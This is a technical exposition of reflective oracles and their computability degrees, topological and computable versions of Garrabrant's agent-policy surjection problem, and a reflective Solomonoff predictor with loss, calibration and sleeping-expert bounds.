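Leike and colleagues describe an algorithm whose guesses converge to a reflective oracle. It numbers all queries and searches through partial oracles. A partial oracle of level k assigns a multiple of 2^−k between 0 and 1 to each of the first k queries.

To test a partial oracle, the algorithm runs the machines in these k queries for at most k steps. A machine that calls the oracle on a query beyond the first k stops without output. If it calls the oracle on one of the first k queries, with value v, it receives 1 with probability v − 2^−k and 0 with probability 1 − v − 2^−k, where a negative result counts as 0. With the remaining probability, it stops without output. The margin of 2^−k comes from Wyeth and colleagues, who doubled the original margin. It ensures that rounding can only lower a machine's probability of giving an output.

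The partial oracle fails the test if, for some listed query (T, x, p), T outputs 1 with probability above p but the assigned value is not 1, or T outputs 0 with probability above 1 − p but the assigned value is not 0. The algorithm can check this in finite time because it only has to consider finitely many steps, coin tosses and answers.

If a partial oracle at level k passes, the algorithm looks for one at level k + 1 that also passes and changes each earlier value by at most 2^−(k+1). If there is none, it backtracks. Level k has (2^k + 1)^k partial oracles, about 10^30 for k = 10, so the algorithm is impractical.

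Rounding a true reflective oracle to the nearest multiples of 2^−k gives a partial oracle that passes the test at every level, so the search never runs out of options. It can backtrack only finitely often at each level, so its choices eventually settle. The values in the final sequence converge because they change by less and less from one level to the next. If a machine outputs 1 with probability above p, the test eventually detects this and forces the answer to be 1, and the corresponding rule holds for 0. The limit is therefore reflective. No one can compute when a particular value has settled, because the search may still backtrack after a very long time. The proof that the search never runs out of options uses Kakutani's theorem, although the algorithm does not.

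Wyeth and colleagues extend the construction to machines with any finite set of outputs, such as an agent's actions. Each output a has its own cutoff qₐ, and the cutoffs must add up to 1 for the completion to be a probability distribution. In the existence proof, *eval* now assigns such a distribution to every machine.

The search also needs extra tests. For each machine, input and output, the answers must not increase as p increases, and at most one of them may differ from 0 and 1. For each output, the algorithm also records the largest p with answer 1 and the smallest p with answer 0. The largest values must add up to at most 1 over all outputs, and the smallest values to at least 1. As the list of queries grows, both sets of values approach the cutoffs, so the cutoffs add up to exactly 1. With two outputs, these tests produce an oracle with a single cutoff instead of the looser kind that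 Leike and colleagues constructed. According to jessicata, one-bit oracles can also replace multi-bit ones if programs query the oracle for the probability of each bit given the earlier ones.

Leike and colleagues use their result to show that reflective oracles cannot serve as halting oracles in general. Suppose a reflective oracle O is limit-computable and some machine that uses O answers every halting question correctly with probability above 1/2. Asking O about this machine at p = 1/2 then gives the right answer with certainty. A program with a halting oracle can compute any limit-computable number, so a new machine could compute O's answer about itself at p = 1/2 to within 1/3 and do the opposite. Because this machine is deterministic, O's answer about it is exactly 0 or 1, and the estimate is accurate enough to tell which. The machine therefore makes O's answer false, which contradicts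 O being reflective.

### A low reflective oracle

The low basis theorem gives a sharper upper bound. Others have remarked informally that low reflective oracles exist, and we derive this as follows.

Describe an oracle by an infinite list of numbers in [0, 1], which contains O(T, x, p) for every query and the cutoff q for every T and x. The list fails to describe a reflective oracle exactly if one of these violations occurs for some T, x and p:

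- p < q, but O(T, x, p) < 1;
- p > q, but O(T, x, p) > 0;
- for some n, T outputs 1 within n steps with a probability above q;
- for some n, T outputs 0 within n steps with a probability above 1 − q.

T's behavior within n steps depends on finitely many coin tosses and oracle answers, so a program can use the list to compute the probability of each possible behavior to any accuracy. Every violation is a strict inequality, so a program can confirm it in finite time. Computability theorists call the set of lists without violations effectively closed.

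We can write each number in binary and merge all the digits into one sequence. We then build a tree of finite strings, keeping a string of length n if the program, reading only the string's digits, finds no violation within n steps. This tree is computable, and it is infinite because a reflective oracle exists and the program never finds a violation in its digits. Every infinite path describes a reflective oracle, because the program would find any violation after reading finitely many digits. By the low basis theorem, some path is low.

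This strengthens the theorem of Leike and colleagues, because being low is a strictly stronger condition than being limit-computable. A consistent guesser can find a path through any computable infinite tree, so it can use this tree to compute a reflective oracle. Correct guesses about ordinary programs are therefore enough to construct an oracle that answers questions about machines that use that same oracle.

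### The degree of finding a reflective oracle

A Weihrauch degree measures a problem with many instances, but so far we have looked for an oracle for one fixed collection of machines. We get many instances by letting every machine also read an infinite sequence y of zeros and ones. Each y is an instance, and the task is to find a reflective oracle for these machines, given y.

Finding an oracle for machines that can read y has the same degree as weak Kőnig's lemma (WKL). To reduce the task to WKL, a single program turns y into the tree of lists without violations. This tree is infinite because the existence proof still works when machines can read y. A second program turns any infinite path through the tree into an oracle.

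In the other direction, let y describe an infinite binary tree. A consistent guesser finds an infinite path by choosing a branch at each node. If only one branch is infinite, it chooses that one. A reflective oracle for y supplies these guesses through its answers at p = 1/2, because its machines can read the tree from y and search both branches. A single program can therefore turn any reflective oracle for y into an infinite path.

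We derived both reductions here, and they also carry over to PA degrees. *On the Uniform Computational Content of Computability Theory* (2015) defines an object as having PA degree relative to y if it can compute a path through every infinite binary tree computable from y. Therefore, an object can compute a reflective oracle for y exactly when it has PA degree relative to y.

### How much depends on the choice of oracle

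Some reflective oracles are much harder to compute than a low one. Wyeth and colleagues consider a machine that never halts. Its cutoffs can be any numbers, and any choice extends to a complete reflective oracle. Every measure, including those that are not limit-computable, is therefore the completion of some machine under some oracle.

We can also set the cutoff on input i to 1 if program i halts and to 0 if it doesn't. A reflective oracle with these cutoffs solves the halting problem, so it cannot be limit-computable, by the argument of Leike and colleagues.

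If the oracle is limit-computable, so are all completions, because a program with a halting oracle can carry out the binary search. The completions include every computable measure and some non-computable ones, such as the measure under which the first bit is 1 with probability q₁ and the second is 1 with probability q₂, where q₁ and q₂ are the cutoffs of M₁ and M₂.

But the completions do not include every limit-computable measure. Kusum explains that the completions under any reflective oracle include one, ξ, that dominates all the others, meaning that for every completion ν there is a constant c > 0 such that ξ(x) ≥ cν(x) for every string x. We can build a sequence by always adding a bit to which ξ gives a probability of at most 2/3, given the bits so far. ξ then gives the first n bits a probability of at most (2/3)^n, while the measure that puts all its probability on this sequence gives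 them probability 1. So ξ does not dominate this measure, and the measure is not a completion. If the oracle is limit-computable, a halting oracle is enough to compute the sequence, so we infer that the missing measure is limit-computable.

Wyeth and colleagues prove that the completions under every reflective oracle include all computable measures. They leave open whether all reflective oracles have any other measures in common. The following argument, which we derived from the effectively closed set above, shows that they do not.

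Let ν be a non-computable measure, and let T₁, T₂, … be a list of all machines. We start with the set of all reflective oracles and shrink it once for each machine.

1. Suppose that every oracle in the current set completed T₁ to ν. A program could then compute ν(x) for any string x. It would rule out oracles that violate a condition until all remaining candidates gave nearly the same probability for x, just as a program finds a unique fixed point. But ν is not computable, so some oracle in the set completes T₁ to a different measure.
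2. That measure gives some string x a probability other than ν(x). Choose a closed interval with rational endpoints that contains this probability but not ν(x), and keep only the oracles for which T₁'s completion gives x a probability in the interval. The remaining set is non-empty and still effectively closed.
3. Do the same for T₂, T₃ and so on.

The sets are closed, non-empty and nested, and they lie in a product of the intervals [0, 1], which is compact, so at least one reflective oracle belongs to all of them. Under this oracle, no machine has ν as its completion. Every reflective oracle makes some non-computable measures available, but no non-computable measure is available under all reflective oracles.

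## A space of agents that contains every policy towards agents

A reflective oracle lets programs respond to one another's source code. In 2017 Scott Garrabrant, a researcher in agent foundations, asked whether agents could respond to one another as freely without an oracle, provided they respond continuously. Let X be a topological space, meaning a set with enough structure to define which functions on it are continuous, and let [0,1]^X be the space of continuous functions from X to [0,1]. Garrabrant asked whether some X has a continuous surjection onto [0,1]^X, so that the map reaches every function in that space.

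Each point of X represents an agent that can cooperate or defect. Agent x observes one other agent y and then cooperates with probability f_x(y), so its policy f_x is a function from X to [0,1]. Policies must be continuous, so that a small change in the observed agent changes the probability of cooperation only slightly. The policy f_x must also vary continuously with x. The map from x to f_x is a surjection if every continuous policy belongs to at least one agent.

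A stronger version of the problem, posed by Garrabrant (2017) in *The Ubiquitous Converse Lawvere Problem*, requires that for every continuous assignment of a policy g_x to each agent x, some agent have the policy assigned to it, so that f_x = g_x. The name refers to F. William Lawvere's fixed-point theorem, which derives fixed points from such a surjection.

### Lawvere's theorem

Let X be the space of agents and Y the set of possible responses, and suppose every permitted function from X to Y is the policy of some agent. Lawvere's theorem then implies that every permitted map from Y to itself has a fixed point.

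To prove this, let d(x) = g(f_x(x)). This policy responds to each agent x by applying g to x's response to itself. Some agent a has this policy, so f_a(x) = g(f_x(x)) for every x. With x = a, this becomes f_a(a) = g(f_a(a)), so f_a(a) is a fixed point of g.

"Permitted" may mean continuous, computable or something else, as long as d is permitted whenever g is. If all functions are permitted and Y has at least two elements, then some g has no fixed point, so no such surjection exists. When Y = {0, 1} and g swaps 0 and 1, this is Cantor's proof that no set maps onto the set of its subsets. Higuchi (2025), in *A Survey on Lawvere's Fixed-Point Theorem*, points out that for a given g, the proof needs only an agent whose policy is d.

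Every continuous map from [0,1] to itself has a fixed point, so this argument does not rule out Garrabrant's space. Such a space would also give a new proof of Brouwer's theorem in one dimension. A similar proof for the square would need a space of agents whose responses are points of the square, with an agent for every continuous policy. No such space exists for responses on a circle, because a nontrivial rotation of the circle has no fixed point.

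### Is the topological question still open?

Sam Eisenstat showed that the map from agents to policies cannot have a continuous inverse. If it did, the agent a in Lawvere's proof would vary continuously with g, and so would the fixed point f_a(a). But the fixed point of the plateau map jumps from below 1/3 to above 2/3 as its parameter changes sign.

Many familiar spaces fail even without this requirement. Suppose distances between agents determine the topology of X, and X is a union of compact sets K₁ ⊆ K₂ ⊆ …. A set is compact here if every sequence in it has a subsequence that converges to a point in the set. All Euclidean spaces meet these conditions. Suppose also that a sequence of distinct agents y₁, y₂, … converges to another agent y.

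1. For a fixed n, consider the largest difference between f_x(y_k) and f_x(y) over all agents x in K_n. Because K_n is compact, this difference approaches 0 as k grows.
2. We can therefore choose k₁ < k₂ < … so that, for k = k_n, the difference is below 2^−n.
3. Some continuous policy g has g(y) = 0 and, for every n, responds to the agent numbered k_n with probability 2^−n.
4. Every agent belongs to K_n for all large enough n, so its responses near y change too little for its policy to be g.

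If no such sequence of agents exists, then X is countable and every function on it is continuous, so we can choose a policy g with g(x) ≠ f_x(x) for every x. Therefore, if agents are described by a fixed number of real parameters and their responses depend continuously on those parameters, there is a continuous policy that no agent implements.

McCallum (2020), in *Brouwer Fixed Point Theorem as a Corollary of Lawvere*, states a theorem that no topological space of agents contains every policy towards agents, but the proof has a gap. It uses a model of RCA₀, an axiom system in which anything computable from existing sets also exists, and needs the model to contain a continuous map from [0,1] to itself but no fixed point of that map. No such map exists, because every continuous map from the interval to itself has a fixed point that is computable from the map. The construction that McCallum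 adapts needs at least two dimensions. Replacing the interval with the square does not repair the proof, because the proof would then need an agent for every pair of policies, and the assumed surjection only provides one for each single policy. We therefore treat Garrabrant's question as open.

McCallum also tries to derive Brouwer's theorem by giving the same set of agents two topologies. The agents are sequences of zeros and ones whose length is the first uncountable ordinal. The set has a finer topology when its members are responding than when they are being observed, which makes it easier for f_x to vary continuously with x. Lawvere's proof still works if f_x(x), each agent's response to itself, is continuous in the coarser topology. McCallum says this is easy to arrange, and that the argument doesn't essentially depend on contractibility (the property that a space can be shrunk continuously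 to a point).

This proof can't be right as it stands. The circle has all the other properties that McCallum requires, so the same argument would prove that every rotation of the circle has a fixed point. As Higuchi notes, a continuous surjection alone does not make f_x(x) continuous in the coarser topology. We conclude that the proof is missing the step that would distinguish a disc from a circle.

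### What computable agents cannot do

Suppose that agents have names, as real numbers do, and that each agent makes two separate choices. Its response is then a pair of probabilities, which is a point in the unit square. Let E(x, y) be agent x's response to agent y, and suppose one program computes it from names of x and y. Could every computable policy belong to a computable agent?

Suppose every computable policy belongs to some computable agent. Let h be Baigger's computable map of the square, which has no computable fixed point. The policy d(x) = h(E(x, x)) is computable, so it belongs to some computable agent a. By Lawvere's argument, E(a, a) is a fixed point of h. But E(a, a) is computable, which contradicts the choice of h. So some computable policies belong to no computable agent.

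With a single choice, the same argument only shows that every computable map of the interval has a computable fixed point, which is true. The argument gives a contradiction only if a program must find the agent from a name of its policy. Such a program would find a fixed point of every continuous map of the interval, which is impossible.

A different argument rules out even a single choice when agents are programs, numbered 0, 1, 2, …, and policies can read these numbers. A program can compute a policy g by approximating E(n, n) to within 1/4 and setting g(n) to 1 if the approximation is below 1/2 and to 0 otherwise. If g(n) is 1, then E(n, n) is below 3/4, and if g(n) is 0, then E(n, n) is at least 1/4. So g(n) differs from E(n, n) for every n, and no agent has the policy g. Higuchi gives the version for responses that are always 0 or 1.

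The rounding policy g may respond differently to two agents that both respond to themselves with probability exactly 1/2, because its estimates may fall on different sides of 1/2. A policy may treat these agents differently because they have different numbers. A universal program can run every program on every input, but some of those programs never respond, and no program can list exactly those that always respond.

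### Eisenstat's table

A reflective oracle O solves the problem of programs that never respond. As in the last section, a computable procedure turns every machine T using O into a machine T′ that halts with probability 1 and gives each of the outputs 0 and 1 at least as often as T does. Eisenstat calls this the totalizing lemma, and constructs T′ by adding a coin toss after each answer in the binary search for T's cutoff q. If the coin lands heads, T′ outputs that answer and halts; otherwise it continues the search. The answers are the binary digits of q, and T′ halts at the nth answer with probability 2^−n, so it outputs 1 with probability exactly q and queries O twice on average.

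Ordinary programs have no such procedure, because applying it to machines that copy the outputs of ordinary programs would solve the consistent guessing problem.

Eisenstat uses the lemma to build a table of policies. The entry f_i(n) is the probability that the totalized version of machine i outputs 1 on input n. Suppose a policy g is computable with O, meaning that some machine i halts with probability 1 on every input n and outputs 1 with probability g(n). The totalized version outputs 1 with probability at least g(n) and 0 with probability at least 1 − g(n). These lower bounds add up to 1, so f_i(n) = g(n). Every policy computable with O is therefore in the table, and a single machine with access to O can take any i and n and output 1 with probability f_i(n).

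Attempts to diagonalize out of the table produce policies that are already in it. Let machine k respond to n by sampling an output with probability f_n(n) and returning the opposite. Then f_k(k) = 1 − f_k(k), so f_k(k) = 1/2. The rounding policy is also in the table. A machine r can ask the oracle whether f_n(n) is above or below 1/2, which gives an estimate accurate to within 1/4, and then do the opposite. This is the contrarian machine, so f_r(r) = 1/2 and the oracle's answer is a fair coin toss.

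We can also apply Lawvere's proof to this table. The response of a pair of machines is a point of the square, and a single number can encode the pair. For a computable map of the square, the proof yields a pair like the two machines of the last section, whose output probabilities form a fixed point of the map.

### Does this solve the problem in spirit?

Eisenstat presents the table as an answer "in spirit". The table provides an agent for every policy in a natural class, and the agents can observe one another without infinite regress. It also has the stronger property in Garrabrant's second problem. For any computable assignment of policies to machines, Kleene's recursion theorem provides a machine that reads its own number and carries out the policy assigned to it.

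Garrabrant wanted this property to construct FairBot, an agent that cooperates with each opponent exactly as often as that opponent cooperates with it. UnfairBot cooperates with probability 1 − p if its opponent cooperates with probability p. When the two meet, each cooperates with probability 1/2. Garrabrant notes that FairBot already exists with reflective oracles, which may offer all the hoped-for benefits of a topological solution, though with more technical complications.

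But the table drops the requirement that similar agents receive similar responses. Its agents are numbers with no notion of closeness between them, so a policy can cooperate with even-numbered agents and defect against odd-numbered ones, even if they all behave identically. Continuity remains only in a weaker form. A policy that depends on another agent's probability may respond very differently just above and just below 1/2, but the oracle influences its response at exactly 1/2.

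The oracle also affects what happens when FairBot meets a copy of itself. The only condition on its probability c of cooperating is c = c, which every value satisfies. We infer from the extension theorem of Fallenstein and colleagues that every c from 0 to 1 occurs under some reflective oracle. In Garrabrant's version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent's payoff is twice its opponent's probability of cooperating minus its own. Two FairBots therefore receive c each, which can be anything from 0 to 1 depending on the oracle.

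The table is also not computable, since no reflective oracle is computable. It works for an idealized community of agents that share an oracle, but it doesn't answer the topological question or change the limit on computable agents.

### Sequences that list every number they compute

Joseph Miller had earlier found a similar way around diagonalization. In *Degrees of unsolvability of continuous functions*, Miller (2004) proves that some continuous functions on [0,1] have no simplest name, meaning one that every other name of the function can compute. The proof relies on unusual sequences of real numbers.

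Let μ = (μ(0), μ(1), …) be a sequence of numbers in [0,1]. A program computes a number x from μ if it turns every name of μ into a name of x, possibly a different one for each name of μ. In a Miller sequence μ, if program n computes a number in [0,1] from μ, then that number is μ(n). The sequence therefore lists every number in [0,1] that any program computes from it.

Given any single name of μ, Cantor's method of nested intervals still computes a number that is missing from the list. But the method relies on approximate comparisons, so different names may lead to different missing numbers. For example, suppose a program r approximates μ(r) to within 1/4, then outputs 1 if the result is below 1/2 and 0 otherwise. If every name of μ led to the same output, μ(r) would have to equal that output, but the program's output always differs from μ(r). So some names lead to 0 and others to 1, and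 the program does not compute a number from μ. In Eisenstat's table, the oracle's random answers have the same effect.

*The Countable Reals* (Bauer and Hanson, 2024) explains why Miller sequences exist. For a sequence a and a program n, let J_n(a) be the smallest closed interval that contains every number consistent with the program's output on some name of a. If the program produces no output on some name, the interval is [0,1]. Let F(a) be the set of sequences whose nth member lies in J_n(a) for every n. Each F(a) is non-empty and convex, and the graph of F is closed, so by an infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's theorem, some sequence μ belongs to F(μ). If program n computes x from μ, then J_n(μ) contains only x, so μ(n) = x. As in the existence proof for reflective oracles, the fixed point may assign any value to a program that never produces output.

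Every name of a Miller sequence has PA degree because, as with reflective oracles, rounding the members of μ that correspond to copies of ordinary programs gives a consistent guesser. Conversely, Miller's results imply that any object of PA degree can compute a name of a sequence that lists, in some order, every number in [0,1] computable from that sequence.

### A universe with countably many real numbers

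Bauer and Hanson use a Miller sequence μ to construct a topos, a mathematical universe with its own sets and functions. Its logic is intuitionistic, so a proof cannot assume that every statement is either true or false. A number in [0,1] exists in this universe if some program computes it from every name of μ. If that program has index n, the number it computes is μ(n). So in this universe μ maps the natural numbers onto [0,1], and the real numbers are countable.

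The same holds for sequences of real numbers. A sequence s exists in this universe if some program m computes all its members from every name of μ. From m and n, one can compute the number ℓ(m, n) of a program that computes s(n) alone, so s(n) = μ(ℓ(m, n)). The functions from the natural numbers to [0,1] are therefore countable too.

If we treat the natural numbers as agents, this is a surjection from agents onto all policies with values in [0,1]. We infer that Garrabrant's problem has a positive answer in this universe if "continuous function" is replaced by "function in this universe". Eisenstat had expected a category similar to a topos to be a more natural setting for the result about reflective oracles.

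Bauer and Hanson then apply Lawvere's theorem to prove Brouwer's theorem in every finite dimension within the topos. This would be circular as a proof of the ordinary theorem, because the existence of μ depends on a generalization of that theorem. Brouwer's theorem is false in the effective topos, the standard universe for computable mathematics, because Orevkov's map moves every point of the square by a positive distance.

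In the topos with countable reals, at least one of u ≥ v and v ≥ u holds for any two real numbers u and v. Bauer and Hanson derive this from the existence of fixed points in one dimension, much as comparison reduces to finding a fixed point of the plateau map. So if an agent has two actions worth u and v, one is at least as good as the other. But Bauer and Hanson also prove that no function from real numbers to real numbers has a jump in this topos, although they leave open whether all such functions are continuous. A function that always picked a best action from u and v would jump where the values are equal, so we infer that no such function exists. The choice between two actions must therefore sometimes depend on how the agent represents their values, even in this topos.

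## A universal predictor that belongs to its own hypothesis class

A reflective oracle can give the probability that a machine outputs 1, but the query has to specify the machine. An agent in an unfamiliar environment must learn from its observations which machine to ask about. The standard idealized method for this is Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964. It uses the bits seen so far in a sequence to compute the probability that the next bit will be 1.

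The method combines hypotheses μ₁, μ₂, …, giving each a positive weight wᵢ, with weights that add up to at most 1. For every finite string x, hypothesis μᵢ assigns a probability μᵢ(x) that the sequence begins with x. The mixture is ξ(x) = w₁μ₁(x) + w₂μ₂(x) + …, and the probability it gives to a 1 coming after x is ξ(x1)/ξ(x).

The mixture dominates every hypothesis, meaning that ξ(x) ≥ wᵢμᵢ(x) for every string x. Suppose a forecaster loses −log₂ p on each bit, where p is the probability it gave to the bit that occurred, so that a forecast of 1/2 gives a loss of one bit. The mixture's total loss therefore exceeds that of μᵢ by at most −log₂ wᵢ, on every sequence and at every length. If wᵢ = 2^−20, the excess is at most 20 bits. If μᵢ generates the sequence, the mixture's forecasts also converge to those of μᵢ with probability 1.

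Solomonoff gave more weight to hypotheses with shorter programs. A hypothesis whose shortest program has K bits gets a weight of roughly 2^−K. In *Solomonoff Induction*, Sterkenburg (2026) argues that convergence depends only on dominance, so it is unclear what the preference for simplicity adds.

### Putnam's argument

A natural choice of hypotheses is the class of all computable measures. The mixture of these measures learns every computable pattern. No computable method can do this, as Hilary Putnam argued in 1963 against Rudolf Carnap's inductive logic, so the mixture is not computable.

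Suppose a program computes a predictor's forecasts. As with the completions earlier, we build a sequence by always adding a bit to which the forecasts give a probability of at most 2/3. Sterkenburg uses 1/2, but we use 2/3 because a program that only approximates the forecasts needs some tolerance. This time the sequence is computable, and the predictor incurs a log loss of at least log₂(3/2), or about 0.58 bits, at every step. It therefore doesn't dominate the computable measure that gives this sequence probability 1.

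Solomonoff induction in its usual form enlarges the class from computable measures to lower semicomputable semimeasures, which include the outputs of programs that may stop after finitely many bits. A program can list all of these semimeasures, whereas no program can list exactly the computable measures. The mixture M of all the semimeasures in the larger class is itself lower semicomputable, so M belongs to its own class.

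However, M's forecasts are ratios M(x1)/M(x), which are harder to approximate than M itself. Sterkenburg generalizes Putnam's argument to show that they are not even lower semicomputable, meaning that no program can approximate them from below. Leike and Hutter had already proved this in another way.

1. Search for a number t such that, after t ones, the program confirms that M gives another 1 a probability above 1/2. The search succeeds because a sequence that continues with ones forever is computable, so M learns it.
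2. Write t ones followed by a 0.
3. Repeat the search from the new string, and continue in this way forever.

The resulting sequence is computable, so M's forecasts should converge to the correct bits. But before each of the infinitely many zeros, M assigns a probability above 1/2 to the next bit being 1, which is a contradiction.

### A halting oracle moves the gap up one level

M's forecasts are limit-computable, so a program with a halting oracle can compute them to any accuracy. The same program can also carry out Putnam's construction against M, producing a sequence that M does not learn. If we enlarge the class to include hypotheses that use a halting oracle, we need a stronger oracle to compute the new predictor's forecasts.

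Kusum notes that with any deterministic oracle, the predictor needs more computing power than its hypotheses, so none of them can describe an environment that contains the predictor.

*Reflective variants of Solomonoff induction and AIXI* (Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor, 2015) considers a weaker deterministic oracle, which reports a machine's output if the machine halts and may give either answer if it doesn't. This oracle is a consistent guesser that must also answer questions about machines that use it. No such oracle can exist, because it cannot randomize its answer about the contrarian machine.

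### The reflective predictor

In the reflective version, a hypothesis is a probabilistic machine that uses the oracle O, reads the bits so far, and outputs the next one. Every machine has a completion, so a list of all machines is also a list of all completions, whereas there was no such list of the computable measures.

Fallenstein and colleagues implement the mixture by rejection sampling. To predict the bit after x, the predictor draws a hypothesis at random according to the weights, computes the probability this hypothesis assigns to x, and accepts the hypothesis with that probability. If it accepts, it outputs the hypothesis's next bit, and otherwise it draws again.

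Suppose there are only two hypotheses, a fair coin and a machine that always outputs 1, each with weight 1/2. After 111, the predictor accepts the coin with probability 1/8 and the always-1 machine with probability 1. An accepted hypothesis is therefore the coin with probability 1/9, and the predictor outputs 1 with probability 8/9 + 1/18 = 17/18, which matches Bayes' rule.

A comment on the forum post *single bit reflective oracles are enough* points out that this method needs weights that a program can compute, and Solomonoff's weights 2^−K are only lower semicomputable. Wyeth and colleagues therefore define a machine Q that refers to its own completion ξ. After x, Q outputs the bit b with probability

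Σ w_ν ν(xb) / ξ(x),

where the sum runs over all completions ν. Q finds ξ(x) by asking the oracle about Q itself, without running Q. The numerator is only approximable from below, but that is enough for sampling. The probabilities of the two bits may add up to less than 1, and the oracle then assigns the remainder. A completion never lowers a probability, so ξ(xb) ≥ Σ w_ν ν(xb). Hence ξ dominates every completion, including itself.

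The predictor can now learn about environments that contain it. One such environment queries the oracle on whether ξ's forecast of a 1 is above or below 1/2, then outputs the bit ξ gives the lower probability. This environment is a machine with access to O, so ξ's forecasts must converge to the environment's true probabilities. Whenever the forecast differs from 1/2, the next bit is certain and the forecast is off by more than 1/2. We infer that, with probability 1, the forecast is exactly 1/2 from some point on, and that the oracle's random answers then approach a fair coin toss.

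Meulemans and colleagues define a variant whose oracle answers questions only about the universal mixture, rather than about every machine. This oracle, too, may randomize when the forecast equals the threshold in the question.

### Hypotheses built from the predictor's own forecasts

Kusum uses computable analysis to study which hypotheses the reflective predictor can compete with. A hypothesis ν is computable from a predictor's forecasts if one program turns every name of those forecasts into a name of ν's forecasts. The names may differ at histories with probability 0 under the measure, since forecasts there do not affect the measure.

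If ν is computable from ξ's forecasts, then ν is a completion too, and ξ dominates it. Kusum proves this by running the program for ν, using O to approximate ξ's forecasts. Repeated binary searches may produce different names, so the simulation stores and reuses each approximation to ensure that the program reads a single name. Every name leads to the same ν, so sampling from the result gives a machine that halts with probability 1 and has exactly ν's forecasts. Completion leaves this machine's probabilities unchanged, so ν is its completion.

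A hypothesis can thus revise some of ξ's forecasts and copy the rest. If a program of K bits specifies the revisions, the revised hypothesis beats ξ by at most K + C bits of total loss on any sequence. The constant C depends on the predictor and the programming language but not on the revisions.

The same argument fails for M. No program can compute M's forecasts, or even approximate them from below, so a hypothesis that copies some of them may lie outside M's class.

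### Models that say nothing about some bits

An incomplete model restricts some probabilities and leaves others open. Kusum considers models that give a computable lower bound l(x) and a computable upper bound u(x) on the probability of a 1 after each history x. For instance, a model may require this probability to be between 0.6 and 0.8 after two ones, and allow anything from 0 to 1 after other histories. Many measures satisfy such a model, and they don't have to be computable, even with the oracle.

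Let d_t be the distance between ξ's forecast for bit t and the permitted interval. Kusum proves that if any measure that satisfies the model generates the sequence, then

2·E[d₁² + d₂² + d₃² + …] ≤ (K + C) ln 2,

where E denotes the expected value and K is the length of the shortest program for the two bounds. The forecasts therefore approach the permitted intervals with probability 1. If K + C = 100, the expected number of forecasts that miss their interval by more than 0.1 is at most 3,466.

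The proof compares ξ with a hypothesis that moves each of ξ's forecasts to the nearest point of the permitted interval. Suppose ξ forecasts 0.5 when the model requires at least 0.6. The true probability is at least 0.6, so a forecast of 0.6 has a lower expected loss. Measured with natural logarithms, the saving is at least 2d², or 0.02 in this case. The total saving cannot exceed (K + C) ln 2, which limits the sum of the squared distances. Kusum extends the theorem to events about the next m bits, with a bound roughly m times as large.

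### A rule that the ordinary predictor can fail to learn

Suppose every even bit of a sequence repeats the bit before it, but the odd bits can be anything. Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane (2011) remark in *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* that any child would quickly learn to predict the even bits, but they prove that M's forecasts of those bits may never converge to certainty.

The failure comes from the probability M assigns to the sequence ending. For a given n, one can construct a string z after which this probability is close to 1.

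1. Start with the empty string and approximate M from below.
2. Whenever M(z0) or M(z1) turns out to exceed 2^−n, add the other bit to z. Each addition removes more than 2^−n of probability, so this happens fewer than 2^n times.
3. When the additions stop, M(z0) and M(z1) are both at most 2^−n. But a program that contains n can print z, so M(z) is at least a constant times 1/n². For large n, M therefore gives almost all of z's probability to the sequence ending there.

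Lattimore and colleagues join such strings into an infinite sequence and then write each bit twice, so the result obeys the rule. Yet infinitely often, just before an even bit, M assigns a probability above some fixed positive number to the sequence ending there. M's probability for the correct bit therefore does not converge to 1, though it stays above a positive constant.

Normalization solves the problem for this rule by dividing M's two forecasts by their sum, which removes the probability that the sequence ends. Lattimore and colleagues proved that the normalized predictor learns every deterministic computable rule of this kind. They left open whether it also learns rules that give a probability for the selected bits instead of a definite value, and they asked for a bound on the total error.

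For the reflective predictor, Kusum settles the case where the rule gives probabilities. Where the rule applies, the lower and upper bounds both equal the rule's probability, and elsewhere they are 0 and 1. The forecasts of the selected bits then converge to the rule's probabilities. For example, a classifier that sees an image and then its label can learn a computable rule for the labels even if nothing computable generates the images. Whether the forecasts of the normalized version of M also converge is an open question.

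For deterministic rules, we can also bound the total error by comparing ξ with a hypothesis that predicts the selected bits with certainty and copies ξ's forecasts elsewhere. The loss bound implies that ξ's total loss on the selected bits is at most K + C bits. Since 1 − p is at most −ln p, the probabilities that ξ gives to wrong values of the selected bits add up to at most (K + C) ln 2.

### Sleeping experts

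A sleeping expert is a forecaster that makes predictions only at certain times. Chiang and Wyeth ask how well the two kinds of Solomonoff induction can use such experts. Suppose several experts take turns, each predicting one segment of the sequence. They prove that the reflective predictor's total loss exceeds the experts' combined loss on their own segments by at most the length of a description of the experts and the switching times, plus a constant. If three experts have descriptions of 30, 40 and 50 bits and the switching times take 10 bits, the excess is at most 130 bits plus the constant.

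The bound holds on every sequence, however it is generated. Each expert may use the whole history before its segment, because a reflective hypothesis is a machine that maps any history to a forecast of the next bit. A new machine can therefore use the forecast of whichever expert is awake.

For M, Chiang and Wyeth prove a similar bound only for experts that predict their segments independently of earlier segments. They do not prove that M fails in the other cases, but the theorem of Lattimore and colleagues suggests that it fails on the rule about even bits. That rule amounts to infinitely many switches at simple times, with one expert awake at every even position.

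### Calibration needs weights without jumps

If a forecaster is calibrated, about 70% of the bits to which it gives a probability near 0.7 turn out to be 1. To make "near" precise, Kusum gives each forecast p a weight w(p) between 0 and 1, where w is a computable real function. Let p_t be ξ's forecast for bit t, and b_t the bit itself. If the weights w(p_t) add up to infinity, then the weighted average of the errors b_t − p_t converges to 0. This holds on every sequence, including one that an adversary chooses.

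The proof treats a persistent error as a chance to beat ξ. Suppose the bits are 1 too often when w(p) is high. A comparison hypothesis raises each forecast from p to p + y·w(p)·p(1 − p) for a small y. With y = 0.1 and w(0.6) = 1, for example, it replaces 0.6 with 0.624. Let W be the total weight so far and S the weighted sum of the errors. The comparison hypothesis has gained at least yS − y²W over ξ. By dominance, the gain can't exceed some constant A, so

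S/W ≤ A/(yW) + y.

As W grows, the first term vanishes, so the average error can't stay above any number larger than y. Since y can be as small as we like, the average can't stay above any positive number. A negative y gives the corresponding lower limit.

To check the forecasts between a and b, Kusum uses a weight that is 1 in most of the interval and falls linearly to 0 near its ends. The weighted frequency of ones then gets arbitrarily close to the interval [a, b]. The theory of logical inductors, which assign probabilities to mathematical statements, uses the same kind of weight.

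The weight must be computable because the comparison hypothesis has to be computable from every name of ξ's forecasts. A computable real function is continuous, so the proof does not cover a sharp cutoff, such as a weight of 1 for forecasts above 1/2 and 0 for all others.

An adversarial sequence can exploit such a cutoff. Let each bit be 0 if ξ's forecast of a 1 is above 1/2, and 1 if it is 1/2 or less. We can derive the outcome from Kusum's theorem.

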